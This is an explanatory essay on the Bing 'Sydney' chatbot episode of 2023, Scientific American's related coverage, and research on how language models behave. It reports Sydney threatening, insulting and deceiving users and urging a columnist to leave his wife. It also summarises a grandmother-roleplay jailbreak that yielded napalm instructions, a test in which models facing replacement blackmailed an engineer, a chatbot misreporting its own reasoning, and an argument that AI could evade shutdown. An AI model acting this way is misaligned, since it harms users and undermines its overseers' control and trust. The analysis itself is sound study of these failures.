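# Scientific American's coverage of Bing's Sydney chatbot and the chatbot failures of early 2023

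## What Bing's chatbot said to users in February 2023

Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, users published conversations in which the chatbot threatened them, insisted on plain falsehoods or declared its love for them. The public came to use "Sydney" for the hostile or lovesick character in those conversations. About ten days after the launch, Microsoft sharply cut the length of chats.

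Newspapers and technology sites covered the episode as it happened. *Scientific American*, a US magazine that explains research to general readers, is of interest because researchers are best placed to judge whether the strange outputs came from a temporary fault in one product or were to be expected of the whole technology. Several of the magazine's articles on chatbots from the following months touch on Sydney only indirectly, but the scientists in them discuss how well anyone understands such programs and how much their makers can control them.

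### How a chatbot writes a reply

Bing's chatbot ran on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long reply takes hundreds of these steps. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

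A model's context is the text available to it at each step. In a chat, this includes the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own replies. Bing's chatbot could also search the web before answering, so its context could include a news story or a user's own posts. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. The programmer Willison (2023) wrote in *Bing* that language models have no concept of truth and simply complete a sentence in a statistically probable way. When the result is a false statement presented as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

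After this training alone, a model will continue any kind of text, including abuse, so developers shape it further. Fine-tuning is a second round of training that changes how the model answers. In one common form, which TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* compared to training a dog with treats, developers reward the model for polite answers and penalise it for bad ones. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the developer puts into the context before the user's first message. It doesn't change the model itself, but like any other text in the context, it makes some continuations likelier than others. "Guardrails" is a loose name for the training and instructions meant to prevent harmful answers, and for filters that block or delete messages.

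Bing's system prompt leaked within days of the launch. Willison thinks the leaked document is genuine and not a hallucination because several people obtained effectively the same text. It gave the chatbot the code name Sydney, instructed it not to disclose that name and to make its replies "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and described its rules as "confidential and permanent". The chatbot then repeated that last phrase word for word in replies to users.

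### From the first complaint to the restrictions

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on a Microsoft support forum that Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta warned the chatbot of a report about its misbehaviour, its answer included the lines "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. According to Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, the customer service representative who replied seemed to have no idea what the complaint was about.

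The thread is weaker evidence than the conversations that followed in February. Mollman's magazine, Fortune, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, although they resembled what users saw later. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* also pointed out that Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it. Microsoft said the Indian tests used "earlier models", which would make the complaint less of a warning about the product it launched. But in 2026, after an investigation by the New Yorker, the company confirmed that it had also tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Bing, on Bing in India, as the Indian news outlet Madhyamam reported. Microsoft had earlier denied using GPT-4 in those tests. The admission does not establish which model answered Gupta.

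Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 in a limited preview with a waiting list. Microsoft (2023) said that it ran on an OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search, promised safeguards against harmful content, and planned to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. The chatbot's system prompt was public a few days later. The first widely shared argument between the chatbot and a user took place on 12 February.

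On 15 February, Microsoft reviewed the chatbot's first week of testing in *The new Bing & Edge*. By then it had testers in more than 169 countries. Microsoft acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could give replies that didn't match its "designed tone". The New York Times published its columnist's conversation with Sydney the next day. On 17 February, in another post in the same series, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one user message and its reply as a turn.

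### False claims

The quarrel of 12 February began when a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The town was Blackpool in England, according to Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*. The film had been out for two months, but the chatbot replied that it was not yet released and was due on 16 December 2022. Asked for the date, the chatbot correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that 2022 could not then be in the future, the chatbot said the current year was 2022.

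The chatbot then became more insistent. When the user's phone showed 2023, it suggested that the phone might have a virus. Later it wrote, "You have not been a good user," and gave the user three options: admit the error and apologise, change the subject, or start again "with a better attitude". Willison's copy of the exchange shows clickable buttons for the first two. The case matters more than some of the more lurid ones because the user wasn't trying to provoke the chatbot and had only asked an ordinary search question and corrected a wrong answer.

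The chatbot also made false statements outside of arguments with users. Willison relates that Dmitri Brereton checked the examples in Microsoft's launch demonstration and found that many figures in a comparison of two clothing companies' finances were invented. The chatbot gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65, when the figure was $2.00. It also claimed to journalists at The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* noted that it almost certainly could not do this.

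### Threats and insults

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, posted the leaked system prompt on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him and what it honestly thought of him. It searched the web, found his posts and, in the version TIME printed, called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Willison reproduced a differently worded reply and the full question, in which von Hagen also asked whether protecting its rules from him or not harming him mattered more. In that reply, the chatbot said its rules mattered more and added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first."

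That sentence became the best-known line of the affair, but it reads differently in context, because the question had already set the rules against von Hagen's safety and asked for a ranking. The reply also said that if he did cause harm or asked for harmful content, the chatbot would perform the task with a disclaimer, summarise search results harmlessly, or do a similar but harmless task. Those are the safety instructions from the leaked system prompt, lightly reworded. The only concrete threat in the message was to report him to the authorities if he tried to hack the chatbot again. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel at risk from Bing, because its abilities were limited, but that he was "scared in the long term".

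The exchange with Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, was cruder. Lazar posted a screen recording on 16 February, and TIME quoted the chatbot's threat from it: "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The chatbot added that it could expose and ruin him, and then the messages disappeared from the screen. In his caption, which My Modern Met reproduced, Lazar wrote that the chatbot threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist. Neither the caption nor TIME's account includes the question that set off the threat, so a reader cannot tell how hard Lazar had been pushing the chatbot.

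Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, challenged the chatbot about its accuracy. According to Fortune's (2023) retelling of the agency's report of Friday 17 February, the chatbot complained about unflattering news coverage, denied having made any errors, and then accused him of spreading falsehoods. It ended by comparing him to Hitler, calling him "one of the most evil and worst people in history", and also made remarks about his face, teeth and height. O'Brien knew that the program could not think or feel, but he was still shaken. He told NPR that understanding the basics of how it works does not stop a person from becoming "deeply unsettled" (WHYY, *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, 2023).

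### Declarations of love

Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of 14 February. His newspaper printed the entire transcript alongside his column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). He began by asking about its name, its rules and how it felt about them, and got bland answers. He then asked what its "shadow self" was like, using the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that holds hidden and repressed desires. At first the chatbot answered that it did not know whether it had one. Roose asked it to imagine that it did, and to be "as unfiltered as possible".

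The chatbot began its reply to Roose with a disclaimer ("Please remember that this is not the real me"), then listed many wishes, including to be free, to be powerful, to break its rules and to be alive. Roose wrote back that he liked how honest and vulnerable it was being. When he asked more questions, it expressed more dark wishes. An error message almost immediately replaced one answer, about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, apparently because a safety filter had caught it.

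After about an hour, the chatbot offered to tell Roose a secret, gave its name as Sydney and wrote, "I'm in love with you." Roose answered that he was happily married. It replied that he and his wife did not love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner together, though it had no information about the evening beyond what he had typed. It told him to leave her. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him sensible advice with links, then pleaded again for his love.

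Roose acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot beyond ordinary use. That explains its dark wishes fairly well, since he had explicitly asked for them. It explains its declarations of love less well, because although he had been warm and had invited it to confide in him, he had not asked for a romance and spent much of the second hour trying to end the romantic talk. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had responded this way.

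### What the transcripts can prove

There is no serious doubt that the chatbot produced text of this kind. Reporters at several news organisations got similar results themselves, Lazar had a recording, and Microsoft's executives discussed Roose's conversation as a real one. Individual screenshots are weaker evidence because they are easy to fake, and Silicon Republic cautioned at the time that the shared conversations were difficult to confirm. Willison first thought the Avatar quarrel looked like a prank, but he decided it was probably real because it fitted the other examples and the user's Reddit history looked genuine.

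The published conversations are close to useless for judging how often the chatbot gave strange replies, because people post those and leave out the dull ones. Later writers then chose from what people had posted. The round-up *AI #1*, for example, drew on a list that another author had compiled from "the most prominent and clear examples". Some of the users were also trying to get a reaction. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, got the chatbot to vow revenge on von Hagen, according to Axios. Provocation does not excuse the outputs, since a public search engine will have plenty of users like that, but it makes them poor evidence of what someone planning a holiday would have seen.

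Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, told NPR that the strange conversations were "literally a handful of examples" among what were by then a million "tester previews". If that is roughly right, most people who tried the new Bing never encountered Sydney, which is believable. Microsoft had figures that the public did not, but Mehdi gave no exact count. He also did not say whether he meant cases in the news, cases reported by users or cases Microsoft had found in its own logs. According to the same NPR report, many testers, including NPR's, had strange experiences.

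The figure of a million previews is just as hard to use, because a preview may mean a person with access, who might have held fifty chats or none. The figure also dates from around 2 March, when GBH (2023) carried the interview, and by then Microsoft had been limiting chat length for nearly two weeks. Anyone who joined after 17 February added to the total but could never have held a conversation like Roose's. The share of long, personal or argumentative chats that went wrong would be more useful. Microsoft disclosed that only about 1% of chats ran to 50 or more messages, but not how many of those turned hostile. It also reported early on that 71% of testers' ratings of the AI-written answers were a thumbs-up, but these ratings measure whether people liked the answers, and a thumbs-down could mean either a threat or a dull paragraph.

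The company may also not have noticed every case. On 19 February, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". By then, Gupta's complaint had been on Microsoft's own forum for almost three months. Matsakis reported that Parakhin later acknowledged his team had apparently missed some cases.

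## What Scientific American published

Several searches found no *Scientific American* report from February or March 2023 on Bing's threats, but they were not exhaustive, so the magazine may have run one. The coverage they did find is indirect and consists of a reprinted news article about chatbots in search engines; an article and several podcast episodes by the magazine's technology editor, Sophie Bushwick; a long article by the contributing editor George Musser; and an opinion article by the consciousness researcher Tamlyn Hunt. Only Musser alluded to Sydney's behavior, briefly and without using the name.

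### Trust in search chatbots

Scientific American reprinted *AI Chatbots Are Coming to Search Engines. Can You Trust Them?* around 16 February 2023, just as Roose's conversation with the chatbot came out. The article had first appeared on 13 February, the day after the quarrel over *Avatar*. That timing probably explains why it doesn't mention threats. It reported that Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were all adding large language models to their search engines.

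Aleksandra Urman, a computational social scientist at the University of Zurich, suggested in the article that people might trust a chatbot more than an ordinary search engine because a conversation feels personal. A 2022 University of Florida study gave this some support. Participants used the customer chatbots of companies such as Amazon and Best Buy, and the more human-like they found the conversation, the more they trusted the company. As reported, this is a correlation between two impressions, so it could also arise because customers who already trust a company are more inclined to find its chatbot human-like. Trusting a company is also different from believing a particular answer from its chatbot.

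In a survey she had not yet published, Urman asked people about Google Search's "featured snippets", which are extracts shown above the link to a web page, and its "knowledge panels", which are automatic summaries about a person or organisation. Almost 80% of respondents thought these features were accurate, and around 70% thought they were objective. The survey did not cover chatbots, but it suggests how much trust search companies stood to lose. Urman expected conversation to raise trust and the discovery of mistakes to lower it, and she thought enough errors could destroy it. Nobody in the article had evidence on which effect would be stronger.

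Google had just provided an example of the second effect. Its chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in the company's own demonstration, and Google lost $100 billion in market value. Sridhar Ramaswamy said early impressions can matter a great deal. He had a competing interest, since he ran Neeva, a rival search engine that also used a language model.

The article also criticized the secrecy of AI-powered search. A normal search engine lists its sources and lets users decide which to trust, but outsiders rarely know what text a language model was trained on. Urman called the workings of AI-powered search "completely untransparent". This was only partly true of Bing, whose chatbot could search the web and link to pages, as it did when Roose asked about rakes.

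Giada Pistilli, principal ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the speed of adoption. She said new technologies are "thrown at us without any control or an educational framework" for using them. Her criticism applied fairly directly to Bing, because Microsoft learned how its chatbot behaved in long sessions from members of the public, who had no particular reason to expect trouble.

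### Guardrails and the release of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. Bushwick's Scientific American article about it, *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do*, is original reporting with comments from three outside experts. She wrote that the model could analyse images and did better than its predecessor on many exams, but that it still showed bias, hallucinated and sometimes overstepped its guardrails. Without guardrails, she wrote, a chatbot might "churn out threatening messages for a harassment campaign" at a person's request. She did not mention the threats that Bing's chatbot had made to its users a month earlier.

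She did not mention Bing. She told readers that anyone who wanted to talk to GPT-4 would have to pay $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, although the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 since February. She also quoted the scientist and author Gary Marcus, who told the magazine shortly before the release that such models were "like bulls in a china shop", powerful but reckless, and that he did not expect version four to change that. By then the public had been using version four for about a month, and newspaper coverage of Sydney had already provided some evidence for his forecast.

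Jonathan May, a research associate professor at the University of Southern California, pointed out to Bushwick that a model's training data can become outdated. When he asked GPT-4 about itself, it answered that GPT-4 did not exist and that it was GPT-3. Bushwick (2023) repeated the example in her newsletter of 21 March. The error resembles the one in the *Avatar* quarrel, in which the chatbot stated just as firmly that the year was 2022.

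In April, Bushwick returned to the model in the Scientific American podcast episode *What You Need to Know about GPT‑4*. She and her colleague Kelso Harper interviewed no outside expert, so the opinions are largely Bushwick's own. Her main worry was misplaced trust. She said people project thoughts and emotions onto objects and are more likely to trust a machine if they assume it thinks as they do. She compared this to the early days of satellite navigation, when drivers who knew the right road took a wrong turn because they followed the device's directions. She also cited a recent study in which text from ChatGPT influenced people's moral judgments even though they believed it hadn't.

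In one case Bushwick described, a GPT model falsely stated that a law professor had sexually harassed a student, and cited a news article that did not exist. The remedies she reported included more openness about training data, clearer warnings about hallucination, and guardrails that are in place before a company releases a chatbot. But Bing's chatbot had guardrails from the start, including a system prompt full of rules. Without a standard for how companies should test guardrails, and over how long a conversation, Microsoft could have claimed to meet the last demand.

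Scientific American's next episode, *Why We're Worried about Generative AI*, came out in mid-May. By then, Google had announced AI features for email, word processing and search, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was testifying before Congress. Bushwick told her co-host, Tulika Bose, that Google had long kept its language models to itself. The success of ChatGPT and Microsoft's use of the technology in Bing then pushed Google to release its own products.

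Bushwick's best example of a failed guardrail involved a user who told a chatbot to pretend to be his grandmother, who used to tell bedtime stories about her work in a napalm factory. The chatbot supplied instructions for making napalm. Bushwick expected hallucinations to become rarer as models improved but never to disappear. She also expected people to keep looking for ways past the guardrails, with many more opportunities once every browser and word processor contained a chatbot. Another of her concerns was that people who read an AI-written summary might never click through to the article, and she acknowledged that the magazine had a stake in this because much of its web traffic came from Google.

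### Musser on what models do without training

*How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, Musser's May 2023 article, is the most thoroughly reported of these pieces. It is about emergent abilities, which are things a model can do without having been directly trained to do them. The program behind a language model is quite simple, a few screens of code that set up a procedure for completing text, and Musser was puzzled that it produces abilities its inventors cannot explain. Much of the article describes experiments in which researchers looked for internal models of a board game or a fictional room.

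The subtitle lists "trying to break up a marriage" among the advanced tasks that models perform, next to running code and playing games. In the body of the article, it follows passing the bar exam and writing a sonnet about the Higgs boson. This is almost certainly a reference to Roose, and it is partly a joke. But it is a strange item in a list of abilities, because love stories and bad advice about marriages are common in the text that models learn from, and a chatbot needs no surprising new skill to produce more of them. Roose was surprised that the chatbot kept going when he wanted it to stop, which was a failure of control. Musser also wrote of "their users' marriage", as if language models generally did this, although he evidently had a single conversation in mind.

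Musser quoted Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, who studies the inner workings of language models. She said that trying to make the models better or safer without understanding how they work seemed to her "a ridiculous thing to ask ourselves to do." Taken literally, this is too strong. Microsoft could limit a chat to five turns without knowing what caused Sydney's outbursts, just as doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Pavlick's remark is more convincing as a point about guarantees, because an engineer who doesn't know why a model produced a threat cannot say which other circumstances would produce one.

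Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, had a different priority. She told Musser that transparency about the models was "the most important thing to ensure safety". She meant disclosure by companies, and OpenAI had not revealed how it designed and trained GPT-4. In its paper on the model, which Bushwick quoted in March, OpenAI gave both competition and "the safety implications" of such models as reasons for withholding the details. Mitchell and OpenAI were thus citing safety in support of opposite policies. Mitchell's case is strong for outsiders who want to check a company's claims or study the effects on society, but it is weaker as an answer to Pavlick's problem, because a company can have all the details and still not understand its model. Kevin Scott of Microsoft had better access than almost anyone, and he could not tell Roose why the chatbot had declared its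 love.

The magazine revised Musser's article after publication. On 12 May 2023 the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit organisation, copied three paragraphs of the original onto its blog as *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* (2023), and they differ from the current page in several places. Some changes only update the text. The philosopher Raphaël Millière has moved from Columbia University to Macquarie University, and "last week" has become May 2023. Other changes make the article more cautious. The claim that models "seem to achieve genuine understanding" of what they learned now reads "sometimes seem to". A new sentence reports that other researchers confirmed Millière's finding that GPT can execute code, but that the ability breaks down when the calculation is too complicated.

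Musser also discussed the subject with Bushwick in the 2023 Scientific American podcast episode *Should We Care About AI's Emergent Abilities?*. He described a middle position among researchers, between those who call the models mere autocorrect and those who see "Terminators in the making". He thought language models lacked a stable identity or sense of self. If he was right, "Sydney" was a way of talking that the model could slip into and out of, which fits the conversation in which it switched from talking about love to garden tools and back.

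### Hunt's argument about control

*Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* is an opinion article, and Scientific American added its usual notice that the views are not necessarily its own. Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote it after the Senate hearing in mid-May 2023. He had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI.

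Hunt's argument starts from the speed of progress. GPT-4 outperformed 90% of human test takers on a standard bar exam, while its predecessor had outperformed 10%. He expected such progress to lead soon to artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, which could then improve itself without help. His example was AlphaZero, a Google program that reached superhuman strength at chess in nine hours by playing against itself. He argued that a system that improved itself in the same way would become superintelligent and anticipate every attempt to restrain it or switch it off. It could also manipulate people into acting for it. He added that such a system could be dangerous without being conscious, as a nuclear bomb is. He concluded that governments should stop development of models more powerful than GPT-4, by force if necessary.

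The last part of the argument is nearly true by definition. If a system can outthink people at everything, it can get around their safety measures, though Hunt hardly discussed whether it would try to. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that chatbots will soon become such systems, and the comparison with AlphaZero gives that claim little support. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so the program could always determine whether it had won. Hunt did not explain what would serve as that measure for an AI trying to become better at everything. He also cited a survey in which 36% of AI experts feared a "nuclear-level catastrophe", without saying how many experts had answered or how they had reached that view.

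### Where Sydney fits

Bushwick and Hunt disagreed less about the remedies than their tone suggests, since both wanted companies to slow down. Bushwick took seriously the warnings of Hinton, the AI pioneer who had left Google to speak out about the technology, and described how an AI with the goal of maximising a bank's profits might decide to destroy the other banks. But in the May episode she said she worried more about what people would do to each other with AI, through propaganda or scams, for example, than about what it would do on its own. Musser, in his conversation with her, also put bias and misinformation ahead of a robot uprising. Hunt thought the larger danger was only a few years away and might already have arrived.

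Sydney does not fit well on either side. Curious_Evolver only wanted a cinema listing, so a guardrail against requests for napalm would not have helped him. The chatbot was nowhere near a superintelligence and could not carry out its threats, but it could still be hostile to an ordinary user. Bushwick's April remarks about projecting a mind onto a machine come closer to describing the actual harm, because Roose and O'Brien both knew roughly how the program worked and were still disturbed.

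### How much weight the quotations can bear

The experts' comments in these articles are better evidence of what researchers understood in 2023 than of what went wrong with Sydney, since none of them commented on it by name. If someone like Pavlick, whose job is to explain language models, says that the explanation is missing, it probably is, though she also had an interest in saying so because a lack of understanding is a reason to fund her field. Mitchell's comment that the models had "challenged my views" deserves a little more weight than an enthusiast's praise would, because Musser counted her among the researchers who had generally been sceptical of the hype.

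Quotations are much less useful where the experts disagree. Musser quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a program that recombines text it has seen, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who said that it was "certainly much more" than that. Counting the experts on each side would not settle the question. Bushwick's statement that there is "no mind behind it" does not settle it either, and in the same episode she also said that researchers could not really look under the hood.

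The choice of expert matters too. Marcus had written an opinion article for the magazine, listed as *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, so his warning to Bushwick was to be expected. Ben Goertzel, who said in Musser's article that human-level AI was probably not far off, had founded an AI company. Neither fact makes the man wrong, but readers need to know the reasons for a forecast to judge it, and a short quotation seldom has room for them.

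### Claude 4's statements about itself

Before the April 2023 episode, the magazine had asked ChatGPT about its own flaws and published the result as *ChatGPT Explains Why AIs like ChatGPT Should Be Regulated*. It handled a similar situation more carefully in a podcast episode of 1 August 2025 about Claude 4, a chatbot from the company Anthropic. Science Buddies (2025) preserves the episode's original title, *Anthropic’s Claude 4 Chatbot Suggests It Might Be Conscious*, which was bolder than the present one, *Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness*. In the episode, the reporter Deni Ellis Béchard said that Claude had told him it might be conscious, then gave reasons not to make much of this. Claude's system prompt instructed it to be open to the possibility, and its training data included a lot of science fiction about machines that think. When he pressed ChatGPT, which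 denied being conscious, to describe its experience, it used almost the same language as Claude. Béchard also described a test in which researchers told AI models that they were about to be replaced and planted emails about an engineer's affair. The models threatened to expose him. Béchard said a model could learn to do this from human writing about survival, without being conscious. In his accompanying article, *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?*, the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson said that no conversation with the model could show whether it was conscious. His colleague Jack Lindsey thought that it was probably "making stuff up" when it described its experience, though he thought researchers were beginning to be able to test this. They had already compared Claude's account of how it did simple arithmetic with what happened inside the model, and found that Claude described the textbook method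 but had used a different one.

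## Expert explanations and the experiments that bear on them

A chatbot's account of its own workings is poor evidence, so Sydney's complaints about its rules do not explain its behaviour. Within weeks, engineers and researchers offered other explanations, based mostly on the published conversations. Later experiments make some of these explanations more plausible, but none tested the original Bing model.

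### The explanations of 2023

Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes tried to "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked" for an answer. In the longer quotation in Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), the company added that the problem with tone took "a lot of prompting", so most people would never encounter it. On this account, short, polite chats should be safe, and rude users should get rude replies. The quarrel over *Avatar* doesn't fit this well, because it began with a civil question. Roose's conversation fits only partly, since his friendly tone doesn't explain why the declarations of love continued when he tried to end them.

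Other experts pointed to the model's training text. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University thought the chatbot was "basically mimicking conversations that it's seen online", and expected it to stay angry or lovesick once a conversation had turned that way (Inquirer's *Angry Bing chatbot just aping humans, say experts* (2023)). That fits the second hour of Roose's conversation well. Laurent Daudet, cofounder of the French AI company LightOn, suspected that the training text included exchanges that had turned aggressive. The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a similar argument in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. He noted that the training text could include all of Reddit, and thought that guardrails were easy to get around. He also correctly guessed that Sydney ran on GPT-4, and expected a more capable model to be better at making things up. That might explain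 why the chatbot gave a false date, but it hardly explains why it made threats.

Willison theorized that the chatbot's system prompt, which told it to be positive and engaging, conflicted with its training, which pushed it to imitate human exchanges, many of which are neither. This conflict could produce the mixture of menace and affection in the transcripts. The theory explains the affection better than the threats, because many other chatbots are instructed to be cheerful and don't threaten people.

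None of these explanations easily accounts for ChatGPT, which came from the same company, had learned from similar text and seldom behaved like this unless users tricked it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, therefore asked what had happened to the guardrails, and listed four possibilities. Microsoft might have used a new model without ChatGPT's protections, or it might have found a filter too annoying for a search engine. It might have switched the filter off on purpose during the limited release to learn what could go wrong. Or it might have expected the system prompt to be enough of a filter and failed to foresee the trouble.

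Marcus, in *Why is Bing so reckless?*, mostly agreed with Narayanan but questioned whether Microsoft had removed anything, suggesting that the guardrails might have been there but not worked. He guessed that Microsoft had taken the reward-based fine-tuning developed for an older model and put it on a newer one, where it failed. He compared this to a DeepMind program that set records at Atari games and then broke down when someone moved the paddle a few pixels. If he was right, every new version of a model might need its safety training redone from the start.

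Bing's chatbot had some guardrails. The public record doesn't otherwise show which of these possibilities is correct, although Parakhin's admission that his team had missed early complaints fits a failure of foresight better than a deliberate test.

### Improvisation

McGregor (2023), writing for a database of AI incidents, compared the chatbot to an actor in improvised comedy in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*. Such actors follow the "Yes, and" rule, accepting whatever premise a partner introduces and building on it. McGregor argued that the system prompt was only the opening premise. Each message from Roose added to it, and by the time he had asked about a shadow self and praised the answer, the conversation contained far more dark material than cheerful instructions.

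One passage in the transcript illustrates this better than the famous ones. Over four exchanges, the chatbot went from making up names to complaining of mistreatment. Roose asked for the names of the people who had trained it. It named an Alice, a Bob and a Carol, and added a story about Alice baking a cake with salt instead of sugar. When Roose said he couldn't find them on the companies' websites, it replied that they used false names with it for security. He said this seemed unfair. The chatbot agreed, then said that its trainers were hurting it.

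McGregor also tested the idea on ChatGPT. He told it never to answer "two bits", and it agreed. But when he typed "Shave and a haircut...", the first half of a well-known musical joke, it answered "two bits!" and then apologised. A strong cue in the latest message had outweighed an explicit instruction. McGregor thought the filter's refusals could also become part of the scene if Microsoft left them in the context. That would explain why the chatbot asked to change the subject after a deletion, then returned to dark topics as Roose kept writing.

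The idea predates Sydney's launch. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023), published a month earlier, described a user and a language model as joint writers of a dialogue, with the model supplying one character's lines. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) read Roose's transcript in much the same way, and noted that the chatbot's tone changed after a series of questions that assumed it had feelings.

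McGregor claimed too much, however, when he wrote that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech could explain every reply after the opening. Almost any reply would fit at least one of those explanations. He was also wrong that a chatbot always picks the most likely output, because the choice is usually partly random.

Most of the explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the problem. Imitation explains where the hostile sentences came from, tone and improvisation explain how a conversation could bring them out, and weak guardrails explain why nothing stopped them. The accounts of Microsoft's actions conflict, since the company can't have switched off a filter on purpose and also believed that the filter was working. The explanations also differ over blame. Microsoft emphasised what users typed. McGregor emphasised it even more, but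 thought people should treat a chatbot's output as the intentional product of the company that runs it.

### The same question in two conversations

Suppose someone asks Bing's chatbot which rake to buy. In a new chat, the context contains only the system prompt and the question. In the model's training text, practical advice usually follows a question like this, so the most likely reply is a buying guide.

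If the same question comes after twenty turns in which the user has insulted the chatbot and it has answered in kind, the model's internal connections are still the same. As Musser explained in Scientific American, they stay fixed during a chat, and the last several thousand words determine what the model does. But those words can work like training examples, an effect called in-context learning. The context now records a quarrel, with twenty examples of how this chatbot talks to this user, and the next line in a quarrel is often sarcastic or wounded, whatever the question.

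A toy calculation shows how small pushes can add up. Imagine that the model has only two characters to choose from, a patient assistant and a resentful one, and that in a new chat the odds favour the patient one by 10,000 to 1. Let each hostile exchange fit the resentful character twice as well as the patient one. The odds then double towards resentment every turn:

- after 5 turns, 2⁵ = 32, and the patient assistant is still ahead by about 300 to 1;
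- after 20 turns, 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and the resentful character is ahead by about 100 to 1.

The numbers are invented, and turns in a real conversation are not independent pieces of evidence. But in this calculation the odds can also shift back toward the patient assistant, because the shopping question counts as evidence too. If it fits the patient assistant a hundred times better, the odds return to roughly even.

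Something like this happened when Roose asked the chatbot to switch back into search mode and help him buy a rake. The web search probably helped, since it would have put shopping advice into the context. Two turns later, the chatbot said it wanted to be his friend "and maybe more". His other attempts to change the subject had failed. When he asked about films, it said it wanted to watch romantic ones with him, and when he asked about programming languages, it complained that it did not know the language of love.

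### A board game inside a network

This calculation assumes that a model keeps track of what kind of conversation it is in. The Othello study in Musser's article is evidence that a text predictor can keep track of something it never sees directly. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small relative of GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of moves and had no information about the rules or the board. In games it had not seen, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They also trained a version without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so it could not have been relying on memorised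 games.

The team then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They used probes, small networks that receive the main network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Each probe used these activations to predict whether a square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% when they used activations from an untrained network.

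A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. If the network used this internal board, its predicted moves should change to match, and they did. Over 1,000 test positions, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, versus 2.68 without the change.

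Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the Othello network recorded discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. With those labels, a much simpler probe was up to 99.6% accurate. They also found that late in a game, the network often worked out the legal moves before it had the whole board, so the board does not fully explain even this small model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that their internal representations were very similar. The models still had much more trouble producing two legal moves in a row than one.

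Musser called the original network "a nearly perfect player", which is misleading because it learned to make legal moves, not good ones. He also described a study of networks that read a text adventure game. The networks kept an internal record of whether "you" or the chest had the key and updated it sentence by sentence, which is closer to following a conversation than making legal moves is.

None of this explains Sydney's behavior. The Othello study shows that a model can have an internal state that affects its output, but it does not show what state Bing's model was in. An Othello position has one correct description, so researchers could compute it and compare it with the probe's output. Nobody has a comparable way to check a reading of a conversation's mood. A model that correctly detected a quarrel could use that information to calm the user just as well as to insult him.

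### Hostile characters inside models

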